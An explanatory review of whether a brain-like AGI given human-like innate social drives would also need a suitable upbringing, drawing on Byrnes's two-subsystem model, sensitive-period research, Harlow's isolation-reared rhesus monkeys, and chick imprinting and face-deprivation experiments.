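# Upbringing, Critical Periods and Human Social Instincts: What a Brain-Like AGI Would Need From Its Training Environment

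## Innate drives, upbringing and critical periods

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn and make choices by the same principles as the human brain. Some AI safety researchers expect that someone will eventually build it, and they have proposed making it safe by identifying the innate drives behind human kindness, guilt and fairness and building those drives into the machine. Humans are the main reason to think this could work, since they have such drives and many people turn out decent. But humans also grow up in the care of others. Children who went without ordinary care, in Romanian orphanages for instance, often grew up with lasting social difficulties, and so did monkeys that experimenters raised alone. Nothing suggests that either group was born without the usual drives. A plan that specifies only the drives may therefore leave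 out something that the AI's character would depend on.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, set out the proposal at length in a series of posts first published in 2022. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) summarises the current state of the argument. His division of the brain into two parts is his own view, and many neuroscientists would dispute it.

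Byrnes calls the larger part the Learning Subsystem. It consists of the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and some related areas, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. He holds that these areas learn their content from scratch. Evolution supplied the learning rules and the general layout, but the adjustable values (probably the strengths of the connections between nerve cells) start out random, so the output is useless at first. An adult's cortex learned everything it represents, from faces to the idea of debt, during that person's lifetime.

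He calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies its circuits directly, so it does not learn from scratch. These circuits produce hunger, pain, fright and the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. On this account, the cortexes of squirrels and humans run broadly similar learning algorithms, but the two species come to want different things because their Steering Subsystems reward different things, such as burying nuts for squirrels and perhaps earning other people's respect for humans. The Steering Subsystem also contains the social instincts, which are the innate drives and reactions that make other people's feelings, company and approval matter to us. The learned idea of altruism is not a social instinct in this sense, and sits in the cortex with all the other learned ideas.

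Byrnes has several reasons for tracing all motivation, including the wish for justice, to the Steering Subsystem. One is an analogy with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games from a reward signal. If its reward were always zero, it would play random moves forever, and he sees no reason to expect a cortex without rewards to do better. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression and others that orchestrate parenting.

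The claim about the cortex is more open to challenge. Byrnes lists as opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, and people who compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, agrees with Byrnes. Older findings count against the strictest version of the claim. *Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987) reviews studies that reported that when a kitten first opens its eyes, somewhat less than half of the cells in its primary visual cortex already respond selectively to the orientation or movement of what it sees. Learning before birth might account for some of that. If the critics are right, though, some social knowledge is in the cortex from the start, and an engineer who copied only the hypothalamus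 and brainstem would be missing even more than Byrnes thinks.

### Instincts plus experience

Byrnes compresses his proposal into a formula, which he calls somewhat oversimplified:

(appropriate innate social instincts) + (appropriate life experience) = (an AGI with prosocial goals and values)

The first term is there because experience needs something to act on. A wolf that grows up in a loving family is still a wolf. The case for the second term is less obvious, and it depends on a problem that Byrnes (2025) discusses in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics which implies that you are stupid. Byrnes thinks it stings because of an innate drive to feel liked and admired. But your concepts of Rita, politics and insults all formed during your lifetime, in cells that no gene could have picked out in advance. A hard-wired circuit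 has to connect somehow to learned concepts that differ from person to person, so what the drive ends up attached to depends on what the person has learned.

Baby geese show the same dependence in a simple form. Between roughly 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object nearby and follows it from then on. In nature the object is almost always the mother, but if she has been taken away, it can be another animal, a boot or a box. Byrnes offers a guess at the mechanism as an exercise, not as established biology. In his account, a crude detector in the visual part of the brainstem fires when anything vaguely mother-like is in view. During those few hours, its signal trains a separate predictor to recognise whatever the bird is looking at. The training then stops for good, and the predictor's output becomes a source of reward, so the gosling feels good when it is near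 the object or plans to get near it.

Suppose two goslings have identical imprinting circuits, but one spends the critical period beside its mother and the other beside a boot. The first will attach to its mother and the second to the boot, even though both circuits work correctly. An engineer who copied the circuit perfectly could not predict what the copy would follow without knowing what was near it during that period. A specification complete enough to build something and predict how it will turn out therefore has to include its surroundings.

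Human social reactions probably offer more room for this than imprinting does. Byrnes suggests that when we notice someone else's feeling, a faint, involuntary echo of it reaches the Steering Subsystem, where circuits respond according to our own state and how much we like the person. The echo of a friend's pain can produce concern, and the echo of a rival's can produce pleasure. If that is right, kindness and schadenfreude share a mechanism, and a person's history does much to determine who counts as a friend. The plus sign in the formula is therefore misleading, because experience determines what the instincts are about rather than adding a separate share to the result.

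### Sensitive and critical periods

The gosling example also shows that the timing of an experience can matter as much as its content. Most later work uses the definitions in Knudsen's *Sensitive periods in the development of the brain and behavior* (2004). A sensitive period is a limited stretch of development in which experience has a particularly strong effect on the brain. A critical period is a sensitive period in which the experience is essential for normal development and alters performance permanently. Missing the right input during a sensitive period makes the normal result harder to reach later, or impossible if the period is critical.

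Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, class imprinting in goslings as having a critical period and a human infant's secure attachment to a caregiver as having a sensitive period. They use "critical period" throughout the review because the phrase is familiar, but warn that nearly everything they describe is probably a sensitive period. This usage is common in the literature and makes many findings sound more final than they are. Nelson and colleagues also stress that different brain circuits have their own periods, one after another. Even within language, the period for telling sounds apart may differ from the period for learning the forms of words. Knudsen located these periods in circuits rather than in behaviour. He added that behavioural measures tend to underestimate how large and lasting the changes are, because behaviour is the output of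 a long chain of circuits.

Greenough and colleagues thought that the window metaphor explained very little, and they sorted experience by the kind of information it carries. Some information is available to every normal member of a species, such as edges and contrast, movement, and light reaching both eyes. Mammals have evolved to rely on it. The genes lay down a rough outline with far too many connections, and the activity produced by ordinary experience determines which ones survive. They call this process experience-expectant. Other information is specific to the individual, such as where the food is, who is who in the group, or which words the neighbours use. Its arrival can't be scheduled in advance, so the brain forms new connections when the event occurs, at any age. They call this process experience-dependent.

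Vision is the clearest example of the expectant kind. Inputs from a monkey's two eyes start out overlapping in the visual cortex and then separate into alternating bands of equal width. If an experimenter closes one eye early in life, the open eye's inputs keep much of the cortex they would otherwise have lost, and the closed eye sees very badly when it reopens. Closing both eyes does much less lasting harm, which suggests that the inputs compete. Kittens are most vulnerable to the closure of one eye in their first two months and are barely affected if it begins after three or four months. Yet kittens kept in darkness for their first six, eight or ten months were still highly vulnerable afterwards. Visual input therefore seems to help end this critical period, so a designer probably could not reproduce it with a timer alone.

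The standard experiment on the dependent kind compares rats raised in groups of about a dozen, in large cages full of objects that are rearranged daily, with rats raised alone in bare cages. The first group had 20 to 25 per cent more connections per cell in the upper visual cortex. Adult rats respond to such housing too. Rats that could only watch from small cages inside the large one improved little at solving mazes. Greenough and colleagues concluded that an animal has to act on its surroundings to benefit much from them.

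Early care seems to involve both kinds of process at once. Knudsen wrote that the capacity for strong social relationships and for typical responses to stress needs early positive interaction with a primary caregiver, of a particular kind and within a certain period. A human infant's development can rely on there being a caregiver, as it relies on light, but who that person is and what they like and forbid differ from child to child. The distinction gives a designer a rough first way to sort what a childhood supplies, although Greenough and colleagues doubted that the two processes run entirely separately.

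### How a bad childhood does harm

A child from a bad home or institution may do poorly for different reasons, which researchers usually cannot separate because the same children tend to suffer from several at once. Ho and King (2021), in *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression*, describe a family of models that distinguishes deprivation, the absence of helpful input, from threat, the presence of harmful input. An engineer needs a somewhat finer division, into four routes to a poor outcome.

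The simplest way deprivation can impair a child's development is through missing information. The child is able to learn but never gets the experience to learn from. For example, a child whom nobody talks to has no language to acquire, and a child whom nobody comforts has no examples of comfort.

Information can also arrive too late to have its effect. Ducklings that first meet a moving figure after the imprinting period do not follow it, however suitable the figure is. It is much harder to establish whether human social development has similar deadlines, since children who leave an institution later have also spent longer inside it. Ho and King note how difficult it is to separate the effect of age at leaving from the effect of time spent there.

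Chronic stress also does physical damage. Stress hormones and inflammatory signals help an animal through a single dangerous episode, partly by sharpening its memory for similar ones. When they stay high, they wear down the tissue they act on, including the hippocampus, which memory depends on. Researchers call the accumulated damage allostatic load. Ho and King also link poor food and bare surroundings to delayed brain growth and delayed puberty in humans and other species.

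In the last route, nothing is missing or broken, and the child learns accurately from a bad environment. Byrnes's other exercise sketches why small children fear strangers. A brainstem circuit triggers fear whenever an unfamiliar adult is near, unless learned predictors in the cortex signal safety. If the adult stays a while and plays, those predictions change and the fear fades. If the same circuit runs in a house where adults hit people, the predictors learn, accurately, to signal danger. Some evolutionary theories hold that early experience tunes the stress system to local conditions in this way and brings forward adult-like responses. Young rats normally approach an odour that experimenters have paired with a shock, and switch to avoiding it as they mature; rats with a harsh start switch sooner. The human evidence is less consistent. Several signs of early maturation, including puberty,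 are associated with threat but not deprivation. However, at least one study found an early adult-like pattern of brain connections in children from institutions, whose main hardship was deprivation. Ho and King suggest that the absence of a comforting adult may affect children differently from the absence of food or stimulation.

In a brain-like AGI, these routes need different remedies. Designers can add missing information to the training data once someone has worked out what it is. Missed timing matters only if the machine's learning slows or freezes with age, as the brain's does. Some of this effect may come with the brain's learning rules, and designers might add some deliberately to keep good values from drifting. Hunger and stress do their damage through the body. Software needs no protein, and it would have nothing like cortisol unless programmers added it. Byrnes remarks that if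 intelligence turned out to need hormonal signals, someone could write virtual ones.

Learning that suits a bad environment is the most troubling case for an engineer, because the learner has no fault to repair. A faster learner with a longer critical period would only learn the same lesson more thoroughly. The designer would instead have to know which features of a normal childhood teach trust and concern for others, and keep the early environment from teaching something else. A finding of lasting harm in deprived children is therefore of limited use until we know what caused the harm. An orphan's difficulties may be highly relevant to raising an AGI if they came mainly from lacking one dependable adult, but they are irrelevant if they came mainly from malnutrition.

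### What the studies measure

The evidence is also limited because studies of deprivation have mostly measured attachment, sociability, intelligence and psychiatric symptoms rather than values. Nelson and colleagues' account of human caregiving covers stress responses, attention and attachment. The findings Ho and King discuss include IQ, brain volume, autistic and hyperactive symptoms, depression, and disinhibited social engagement, which means approaching strangers and going off with them without the usual caution. Researchers have much less often tested whether deprived children grow up to care less about others, feel less guilt, or judge right and wrong differently. These questions bear more directly on the proposal to give an AGI social instincts, which is a bet that it will care what happens to people.

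Measures of IQ, social behaviour and attachment cannot show whether someone has good values. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand honour and fairness well enough to answer questions about them but are not moved by them, so a normal IQ does not show that a person cares about either. A child can be awkward, anxious or far too friendly with strangers and still be kind. A person can also be devoted to their own family and indifferent to everybody else, which a test of attachment would score as a success.

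## Rhesus monkeys raised in isolation

Testing whether innate social drives are enough on their own would require raising an infant without company, which would be unethical with a child. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, did this with rhesus monkeys from the 1950s to the 1970s. His laboratory took infants from their mothers within hours of birth, chose each one's companions, and followed some into adulthood. The infants presumably had the normal drives of their species, so differences between the groups help show what later experience contributes.

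### Cloth and wire mothers

When Harlow published *The Nature of Love* (1958), most psychologists thought an infant came to love its mother because she fed it. They considered hunger, thirst and pain the basic drives, and affection a habit that formed around whoever relieved them. Harlow objected that such habits fade quickly once the food stops, whereas affection for a mother usually lasts for life. He had also noticed that the 60 or more infant monkeys his staff had raised on bottles clung to the gauze diapers covering the wire floors of their cages, and threw tantrums when someone took the diapers away to replace them.

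Harlow built two artificial mothers to find out what the infants wanted. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, with a light bulb behind it for warmth. The other was a heated wire-mesh body that an infant could climb and nurse from, but it had no soft surface. Eight newborn monkeys lived in cages with access to both. Four got their milk from the cloth mother and the other four from the wire one.

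Both groups preferred the cloth mother. As they grew, the infants fed by the wire mother spent less time on her and more on the cloth one, the opposite of what should happen if feeding teaches affection. The preference lasted through all 165 days of testing. Infants with only a wire mother drank as much milk and gained as much weight as those with only a cloth one, so the wire mother did not provide worse nutrition.

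Harlow then frightened the infants, for instance with a moving toy bear, and they ran to the cloth mother whichever mother had fed them. He also put four of them in an unfamiliar room full of objects that baby monkeys like to handle. When the cloth mother was there, they clung to her at first, but after a few sessions they began leaving her to explore and then coming back. When she was absent, they crouched, rocked and screamed, and their distress scores were twice as high. Four other infants, raised without any artificial mother, were slightly more upset with the cloth mother in the room than without her.

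So the drive for soft contact seems to be innate, but an infant had to live with a particular object before that object could calm it. One infant was born a month early, before Harlow's staff had finished designing a face, so its cloth mother had a plain wooden ball for a head. After 180 days it was moved in with two cloth mothers that had painted faces. It turned both heads around so that it saw only the smooth backs, and did so again each time the experimenter turned them forward. Later it took the heads off. This is a single anecdote, but it resembles the case of the gosling that follows a boot.

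In 1958 Harlow thought infant monkeys loved a cloth mother as strongly as a real one, based on a comparison with two infants living with their own mothers. But his tests covered only the first year of life. When the laboratory's motherless monkeys grew up, they would not breed, and those raised with cloth mothers did no better than the rest. Harlow put 15 of the oldest males and 15 of the oldest females on an island in the Madison zoo for a summer and did not see one normal mating. Anyone who had judged the cloth mother by the infants' behaviour would have approved an upbringing that produced adults who would not breed.

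### Total isolation

In *Total social isolation in monkeys* (1965), Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow put infant monkeys alone in stainless-steel chambers a few hours after birth and kept them there for three, six or twelve months. The infants could see no humans or other monkeys, but they had room to move and explore. The light was always on. White noise at 70 decibels covered the sounds of the building, although a loud noise in the corridor could still make an infant freeze.

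The three-month group had six monkeys. They went into a state of shock when released, and one refused to eat and died within days. The survivors recovered within about a month and played normally with other infants their age.

Six months of isolation did far more damage. The experimenters tested these monkeys in a playroom with normal monkeys of the same age every day for eight months. The isolates explored, approached others, threatened and played less than the normal monkeys. They spent much of their time huddled, rocking or clasping themselves, and the normal monkeys often attacked them without provocation. Between the fifth and eighth months, the isolates began to play a little with each other, but never with the normal monkeys. Monkeys isolated for twelve months did not show even the simplest kind of play. The experimenters stopped those tests after ten weeks because the normal monkeys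 were badly injuring the isolates.

Abnormalities continued into adulthood. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes consistently abnormal sexual, aggressive and maternal behaviour in adults that had spent at least their first six months in total isolation. However, *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977) cites earlier work in which isolates matched normally raised monkeys on all but complex learning tasks, so a test of general ability would have missed most of what was wrong with these animals.

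### What each companion supplies

The chamber deprived the monkeys of their mothers, playmates, touch and most of the variety of ordinary surroundings at once. Comparing isolation with milder conditions gives some idea of which losses mattered.

In partial isolation, monkeys lived alone in bare wire cages from which they could see, hear and smell others but not touch them. They sucked on themselves compulsively, repeated the same movements, and became detached from their surroundings. Some kept this up for years and came to attack their own arms and legs, occasionally biting to the bone. Watching other monkeys was therefore a poor substitute for interacting with them. Similarly, Greenough and colleagues found that rats gained little from watching a rich environment through bars.

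Harlow's group also kept some infants with their mothers but away from other young monkeys. When these infants later met playmates, they tended to be fearful or unusually aggressive. Other infants grew up together without a real or artificial mother, and they kept clinging to one another long after ordinary infants would have moved on to play. Both groups fared better than the monkeys raised in total isolation.

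Harry and Margaret Harlow first concluded, in *Social Deprivation in Monkeys* (Scientific American), that relations with other young monkeys might matter even more than maternal care. Harlow later described the two as complementary. On this view, a mother gives an infant enough security to explore. Play with age-mates then teaches it to get along with others, which it must learn before its aggression matures. That would explain why monkeys with a mother but no playmates were aggressive, and why those with playmates but no mother clung. The conditions also differed in other ways, so this explanation is reasonable but not established.

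An infant monkey's companion may not have to be another monkey. Wood, Mason and Kenney (1979), in *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys*, compared monkeys raised with dogs to monkeys raised with inanimate surrogates, in outdoor cages with plenty to look at. At 18 to 30 months old, the monkeys raised with dogs looked at pictures more often and for longer, and responded more to novelty and complexity. Unlike a cloth mother, a dog moves about and reacts to what the infant does. However, the experiment measured interest in pictures, so it cannot show whether a dog teaches a monkey how to treat other monkeys.

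### Motherless mothers

Some isolated females would not mate when they matured, so the laboratory impregnated them by force. Harlow and Suomi call them motherless mothers. Most ignored or abused their first infants, and several killed theirs. Abusive mothers commonly pushed the infant's face into the floor and rubbed it back and forth.

The surviving infants clung to their mothers' backs and worked their way round towards the breast, day after day, while the mothers tried to dislodge them. The mothers gradually became less brutal. From the fourth month, the infants that had won close contact received less punishment than the infants of normal mothers and had more access to the nipple. The mothers who had accepted their first infant in this way were adequate or good mothers to their later babies. Most of those who had ignored or abused their first infant for the experiment's full six months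 were bad mothers to the later ones too.

Harlow and Suomi thought that the infants had acted as accidental therapists. If so, the circuits for parenting were present all along, as Byrnes's account of the hypothalamus suggests, and close contact with an infant brought them into use. But an infant could help its mother only if she let it live. The mothers who improved may have been less damaged from the start, in which case they would have treated later babies better anyway. The recovery was also narrow, because these females still behaved abnormally towards males.

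These females' history as mothers bears more directly on an AI with human-like social instincts than the play scores do, because whether a mother feeds her infant or crushes it is about as close as this research comes to measuring concern for another. A female could have the maternal instinct and still kill her first baby.

### Reacting to a threat and reading a face

Two experiments from the 1960s help to separate an innate reaction from the ability to make use of it.

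Gene Sackett (1966), in *Monkeys Reared in Isolation with Pictures as Visual Input*, raised infants alone for nine months, with colour slides as the only variety in what they saw. Some slides showed monkeys doing various things and others showed no monkeys. Pictures of infants and of threatening monkeys produced the most activity of every kind. Between about 80 and 120 days of age, the threat pictures also produced much distress. The infants could turn slides on by touching a lever, and during those weeks they rarely chose the threatening ones.

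No monkey had ever threatened these infants or taught them what a threat looks like. Sackett concluded that the fear is inborn and appears at a certain stage of development. His result fits Byrnes's proposal that the brainstem contains innate detectors.

In *Communication of Affects Between Feral and Socially Isolated Monkeys* (1967), Robert Miller, William Caul and Arthur Mirsky tested whether monkeys raised in isolation could use facial expressions to cooperate. They put two monkeys in separate places. One could see a signal that warned of an electric shock but could not prevent the shock. The other had a lever that would prevent the shock for both of them, but it could see only the first monkey's face, on a television screen. To avoid the shock, it had to notice the first monkey's alarm and press the lever in time.

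Monkeys that had grown up in the wild could tell from another monkey's face on a screen when to use the lever to avoid a shock. Monkeys that had spent their first year in total isolation could not, whether the face belonged to a wild-born monkey or another isolate. The isolates' own faces were also less informative to a partner. The experimenters had first taught the animals to avoid the shock when they could see the signal themselves, so the isolates' difficulty was not with the lever.

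An isolate can therefore be born ready to fear a threatening face and still be unable to learn about its surroundings from another monkey's expression. The two studies used different animals and different kinds of isolation, and the second involved only a handful of monkeys. The isolates might also have failed because they were too disturbed to watch the screen, rather than because they lacked the skill. Later experimenters raised monkeys without any sight of faces, which helps to separate the two possibilities. If the skill depends on experience, an engineer who copied only the innate detector would get a system that was alarmed by others without understanding them.

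### Repair by younger monkeys

For some years, researchers at the Wisconsin laboratory believed that six months of total isolation permanently damaged a monkey's social behavior. They had tried showing isolates slides of other monkeys, introducing them gradually to the test room, and shocking them for failing to approach others. These methods helped little, and neither did placing isolates with normal monkeys of the same age, who attacked them.

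Four monkeys isolated for six months did better when given heated cloth surrogates. Within days they were clinging to the surrogates, and they rocked and clasped themselves less. When the experimenters housed them in pairs two weeks later, they began to play almost immediately, but their play was clumsy and had not improved six months later. Harlow and Suomi reasoned that the monkeys had learned to accept touch from the surrogates but could learn nothing more from them.

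The experimenters wanted companions for the isolated monkeys that would cling without attacking and whose own social skills were still developing, so they chose normal infants three or four months old. The four "therapists" were females who had lived with simple surrogate mothers and played together for two hours a day. The four isolates were six-month-old males who had spent their whole lives in total isolation. Each isolate met one therapist for two hours a day, three days a week, for a month. Over the next 20 weeks, the sessions increasingly took place in a playroom, where two isolates met two therapists.

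At first the isolates huddled in a corner, and the therapists approached and clung to them. In the home cages the isolates were clinging back within a week and playing within two, but both steps took about a month in the larger playroom. As the therapists grew up, their games became more complicated at a pace the isolates could follow. By the age of one year the isolates were hard to tell from the therapists in exploration, movement and play. Their rocking and repetitive movements were near normal after four months of therapy and had fallen to the therapists' level after six. Social contact recovered completely, as did play in the home cage. Play in the playroom recovered well, but not quite completely.

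Male and female rhesus monkeys play differently. Males wrestle and pretend to bite, whereas females mostly chase each other and touch very little. The therapists were all female and played only female games, yet by the end the isolated males were mostly wrestling. Harlow and Suomi concluded that the males could not have learned this by imitating the therapists alone. The males seem to have already had this style of play in them, and needed a willing partner to bring it out but not a model to copy. A designer could find this mildly encouraging, since it suggests that not everything in a normal childhood has to be demonstrated.

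Stephen Suomi and Harlow's *Social Rehabilitation of Isolate-Reared Monkeys* (1972) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, so it should not count as a second success. Melinda Novak and Harlow extended the result in *Social Recovery of Monkeys Isolated for the First Year of Life* (1975). They used younger therapists with monkeys isolated for a full year, the group that had shown no recovery before. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, a later review of the evidence for treating traumatised apes, describes the outcome as similar to that for six-month isolates.

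Adults were harder to help. Strongin and colleagues worked with one female who had spent her first nine months in total isolation and most of the next ten years alone in a wire cage. They housed her with a three-month-old infant for 20 weeks. Her social behaviour rose from 0.7% of what observers recorded in the first four weeks to 16.6% in the last four. She slept beside the infant, groomed it a little and sometimes let it nurse, but her slapping and biting of herself did not reliably decline. She got on equally well with an unfamiliar infant. When she moved in with six other adult isolates, her social behaviour dropped to zero for two weeks, and she was still avoiding company months later. She was only one animal, and other adult isolates were a harsh test. An earlier case, a 15-year-old male from partial isolation, also learned to interact with an infant but kept biting and slapping himself.

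### Sensitive or critical

In the therapist studies, monkeys recovered after six months of isolation and even after a year. This contradicts a popular summary of Harlow's work, the University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments*, which states that the harm was reversible only if isolation lasted less than 90 days, and that no later exposure to mothers or peers could help. If the summary were right, monkeys would have a critical period for company in Knudsen's sense.

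Harlow (1958) gave cloth and wire mothers to four infants that had reached 250 days of age without a surrogate. They screamed, tried to escape and kept as far away as they could, and he first thought that the critical period for love had passed. The panic lasted between 12 and 48 hours. Within ten days the infants were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, roughly half as long as infants that had known one from birth. Two months later her presence halved their distress in a strange room, although they approached her more hesitantly. Harlow then wrote that nobody could question their love for her. But in *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) concluded that infants who first met a surrogate at about eight months could not form a lasting tie.

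His change of mind shows how much the conclusion depends on the test. The monkeys easily recovered clinging, but may not have recovered the ability to form a lasting bond. Recovery in the therapist study also depended on the kind of help. Experimenters had called the damage permanent after trying age-mates, who made the monkeys worse, but the failure of one remedy doesn't show that no other would work.

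The timing of isolation still seems to matter. Lecture notes from Columbia University report that isolation beginning after 18 months did not have such consequences, which suggests that monkeys are especially vulnerable early in life. The adult cases also suggest that repair gets harder with age. However, those adults had spent many more years alone than the young isolates, so the effects of age are hard to separate from those of accumulated habit, as they are for children who leave institutions late. Harlow and Suomi said they did not know the oldest age at which an isolate could recover. According to a 2025 review, *The (un-)Social Brain in Isolation*, the effects of early isolation in primates persist into adulthood but may be reversible in certain cases. On this evidence, the first year is a sensitive period for monkeys, but nobody has shown that it is a critical period for social behaviour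 as a whole.

The therapist studies ended while the animals were still juveniles, but many of the worst effects of isolation appear later, in mating, aggression and the care of young. A monkey that plays well at one year old may still be a poor parent. The cloth mother looked like a success in 1958 for the same reason, because the monkeys had only been studied when young.

### Sudden release

Some of the harm may come from the sudden change when an infant is moved from six months in a quiet steel box to a bright room full of strangers, rather than from what it missed in isolation. John Fuller, who raised puppies in isolation, argued in 1967 that much of their disturbance came from the stress of leaving it and not from a failure to develop.

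The monkeys isolated for three months fit his explanation. They collapsed on release but recovered within weeks, as one would expect if the shock caused the damage and their social learning had not yet fallen far behind. Infants raised without surrogates panicked at 250 days, but this also looks like a reaction to novelty, since it passed within two days.

Fuller's idea explains the effects of longer isolation less well. If sudden release were the main cause, gradual introduction to the test room should have prevented most of the harm, but it helped only a little. The shock of release also doesn't easily explain why females failed as mothers years later, though an early trauma could have lasting effects.

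Treatment after release could also have added to the damage. The isolates were tested among normal monkeys that attacked them, often for months, so their scores mix the effects of isolation with those of the attacks. The therapist study avoided this problem by starting in the home cage with one small, affectionate partner, and the therapy worked. But the study changed the pace, setting and companion all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

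An AI that moved straight from a sheltered training environment into the world might face a similar shock, and the monkey studies suggest that who it met there would matter as much as how abrupt the move was. The comparison is loose, because part of a monkey's shock is physical stress.

### Samples, ethics and the step to humans

The groups in these experiments were tiny, with eight infants in the main surrogate study, six in the three-month isolation group, four isolates in the therapist study and one female in Strongin and colleagues' experiment. Many animals also lived or played in pairs and influenced each other, so their results were not independent. The largest effects, such as a complete absence of play after a year alone, are convincing even with small samples, but finer comparisons, such as between monkeys with a mother and monkeys with playmates, are much less reliable.

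Larger studies are unlikely to settle these questions. The laboratory restrained females for mating on what it called a "rape rack", and it called one of its isolation chambers a "pit of despair". *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, a 2017 review of primate research, notes that such extreme procedures were controversial and that ethical rules would most likely forbid them. John Gluck, who helped run the study of the adult female, published a paper on the history and ethics of Harlow's work in 1997. The American Anti-Vivisection Society, a campaign group, argues in its *Maternal Deprivation Report* that the studies also yielded little. It says they confirmed that early deprivation is harmful, which was already clear from clinical experience and common sense, and that most of the finer findings do not hold even from one macaque species to another. The society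 has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but researchers also support the point about species. Strongin and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which rhesus and pigtail macaques behaved differently on release from total isolation.

Strongin and colleagues report that isolated chimpanzees, which are closer to humans than macaques are, behave very much like isolated rhesus monkeys. This makes it more likely that humans, too, need early company for normal social development, but it doesn't show how much they need or by what age. Harlow equated six months of isolation for a monkey with two years in an orphanage for a child, because monkeys grow up four or five times faster. But orphanages have other children in them, and usually some adults, so even a bad one is closer to peer rearing with poor care than to isolation in a steel chamber. Human children also learn through language, so adults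 can explain things that a monkey could only pick up by dealing with others. A child in a neglectful institution, however, may hear very little language.

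## Laboratory experiments on timing and missing input

Harlow's totally isolated monkeys missed so much at once that it is impossible to tell from their later behaviour which loss did the damage. Other experimenters, working with chicks, mice and a few monkeys, have withheld one input at a time or supplied it earlier or later than usual, and some have then tried to undo the effect.

### Imprinting in chicks

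In Byrnes's account of imprinting in goslings, a crude detector trains a more exact one for a few hours and then stops for good. McCabe's *Filial Imprinting* (2026) reviews experiments on domestic chicks that support this outline but change several details.

Chicks that have never seen another bird tend to approach a model of a jungle fowl, the hen's wild ancestor. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, the natural arrangement of the eyes and mouth attracts them. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* adds self-propelled movement and the colour red, which is prominent on a hen's head. The bias is broad enough that chicks will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. Chicks don't develop the bias if they sit quietly in a dark incubator, but the mild stress of handling is enough to bring it on.

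Learning then attaches the chick to one particular object. Fifteen minutes in front of a rotating red box or blue cylinder that is lit from inside produces a preference lasting at least two days. Experimenters measure the preference by letting the chick choose between two objects and calculating what percentage of its approach goes to the familiar one. A score of 50 means no preference and 100 means a complete one. An hour of training gives about the same score as fifteen minutes, but showing the chick the other object the next day then weakens the preference less.

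The bias and the learning depend on different parts of the brain. The learned memory forms in a small region of the chick's forebrain called the IMM. When experimenters removed this region, chicks lost their acquired preference for a coloured box but kept some of their preference for a stuffed fowl. A toxin that impairs imprinting leaves the innate bias intact.

The whole process runs roughly as follows:

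1. After the chick's first mild disturbance, make it approach anything with a face-like head or animal-like movement.
2. Store the appearance of the object it spends time near.
3. At first, favour objects slightly different from the stored one, so that the chick sees its target from several sides. With longer exposure, favour the stored object itself.
4. Consolidate the memory during sleep over the next several hours.
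5. After some days, stop forming new attachments and go on using the stored appearance to decide what to follow.

Sleep has to come at the right time for chicks to keep a learned preference. In one experiment, chicks watched a red box for two hours in total. Half of them could then rest in the dark from the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began, while the others stood in a wheel that disturbed their sleep by turning for a minute at a random point in every half hour. The groups swapped conditions for the next six hours. The chicks that rested first averaged a preference score of 85, and those that rested second averaged 56, which is close to no preference.

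Drugs that act on receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, can also shift the end of the sensitive period. Drugs that block the A type of receptor or activate the B type extended the period when injected into the IMM on the fourth day after hatching. Drugs with the opposite actions suppressed imprinting on the first day. Thyroid hormones also help set the period's timing, but extra hormone could not extend it beyond about ten days.

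These results differ from Byrnes's sketch in two ways. In the sketch, the crude detector mainly trains the learned memory, although he allowed that it might also steer the bird later. In chicks, the detector attracts the bird directly, even without the learned memory. Byrnes also supposed that the learned attachment never changes after the critical period, but chicks that imprinted on a box and then lived with other chicks lost some of their preference for the box. An early attachment can therefore weaken if the bird later meets a better object.

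The innate bias and the learning also reinforce each other. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that chicks form stronger preferences for objects they already favour, so the bias makes a chick more likely to attach to its mother.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

The chicks always had something to attach to, whereas the infant monkeys in Sugita (2008), *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, saw no faces at all for their first 6 to 24 months. Sugita raised them in cages with toys and decorations, and then tested them with photographs. They preferred human and monkey faces to other things, and could tell individual faces apart in both species. Each monkey then spent a month seeing the faces of only one species, human or monkey. Soon afterwards it could distinguish faces of that species, but had difficulty regaining the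 ability with the other.

In the blog post *Face perception after no experience of faces*, Bownds (2008) wrote that this established that the brain has a special system for faces, organised at birth. A later experiment makes that conclusion look premature.

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) compared three rhesus monkeys that grew up without seeing faces with four that lived among other monkeys. People wearing welders' masks raised the three, played with them several times a day, and gave them toys and furry surrogates that moved when the infants did. The infants could hear and smell other monkeys from behind a curtain. The researchers then showed the monkeys pictures while scanning their brains.

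Face patches are small areas of the temporal cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. In normal monkeys they appear gradually over the first five or six months of life, and all four control monkeys had them by 200 days. The three deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face patches, although the areas that respond to hands, bodies and scenes had formed in the usual places. Their hand-selective areas were somewhat larger than the controls', perhaps because the monkeys had seen so much of their own hands and their keepers' gloves. The cortex seems to have specialised in what the animals had seen.

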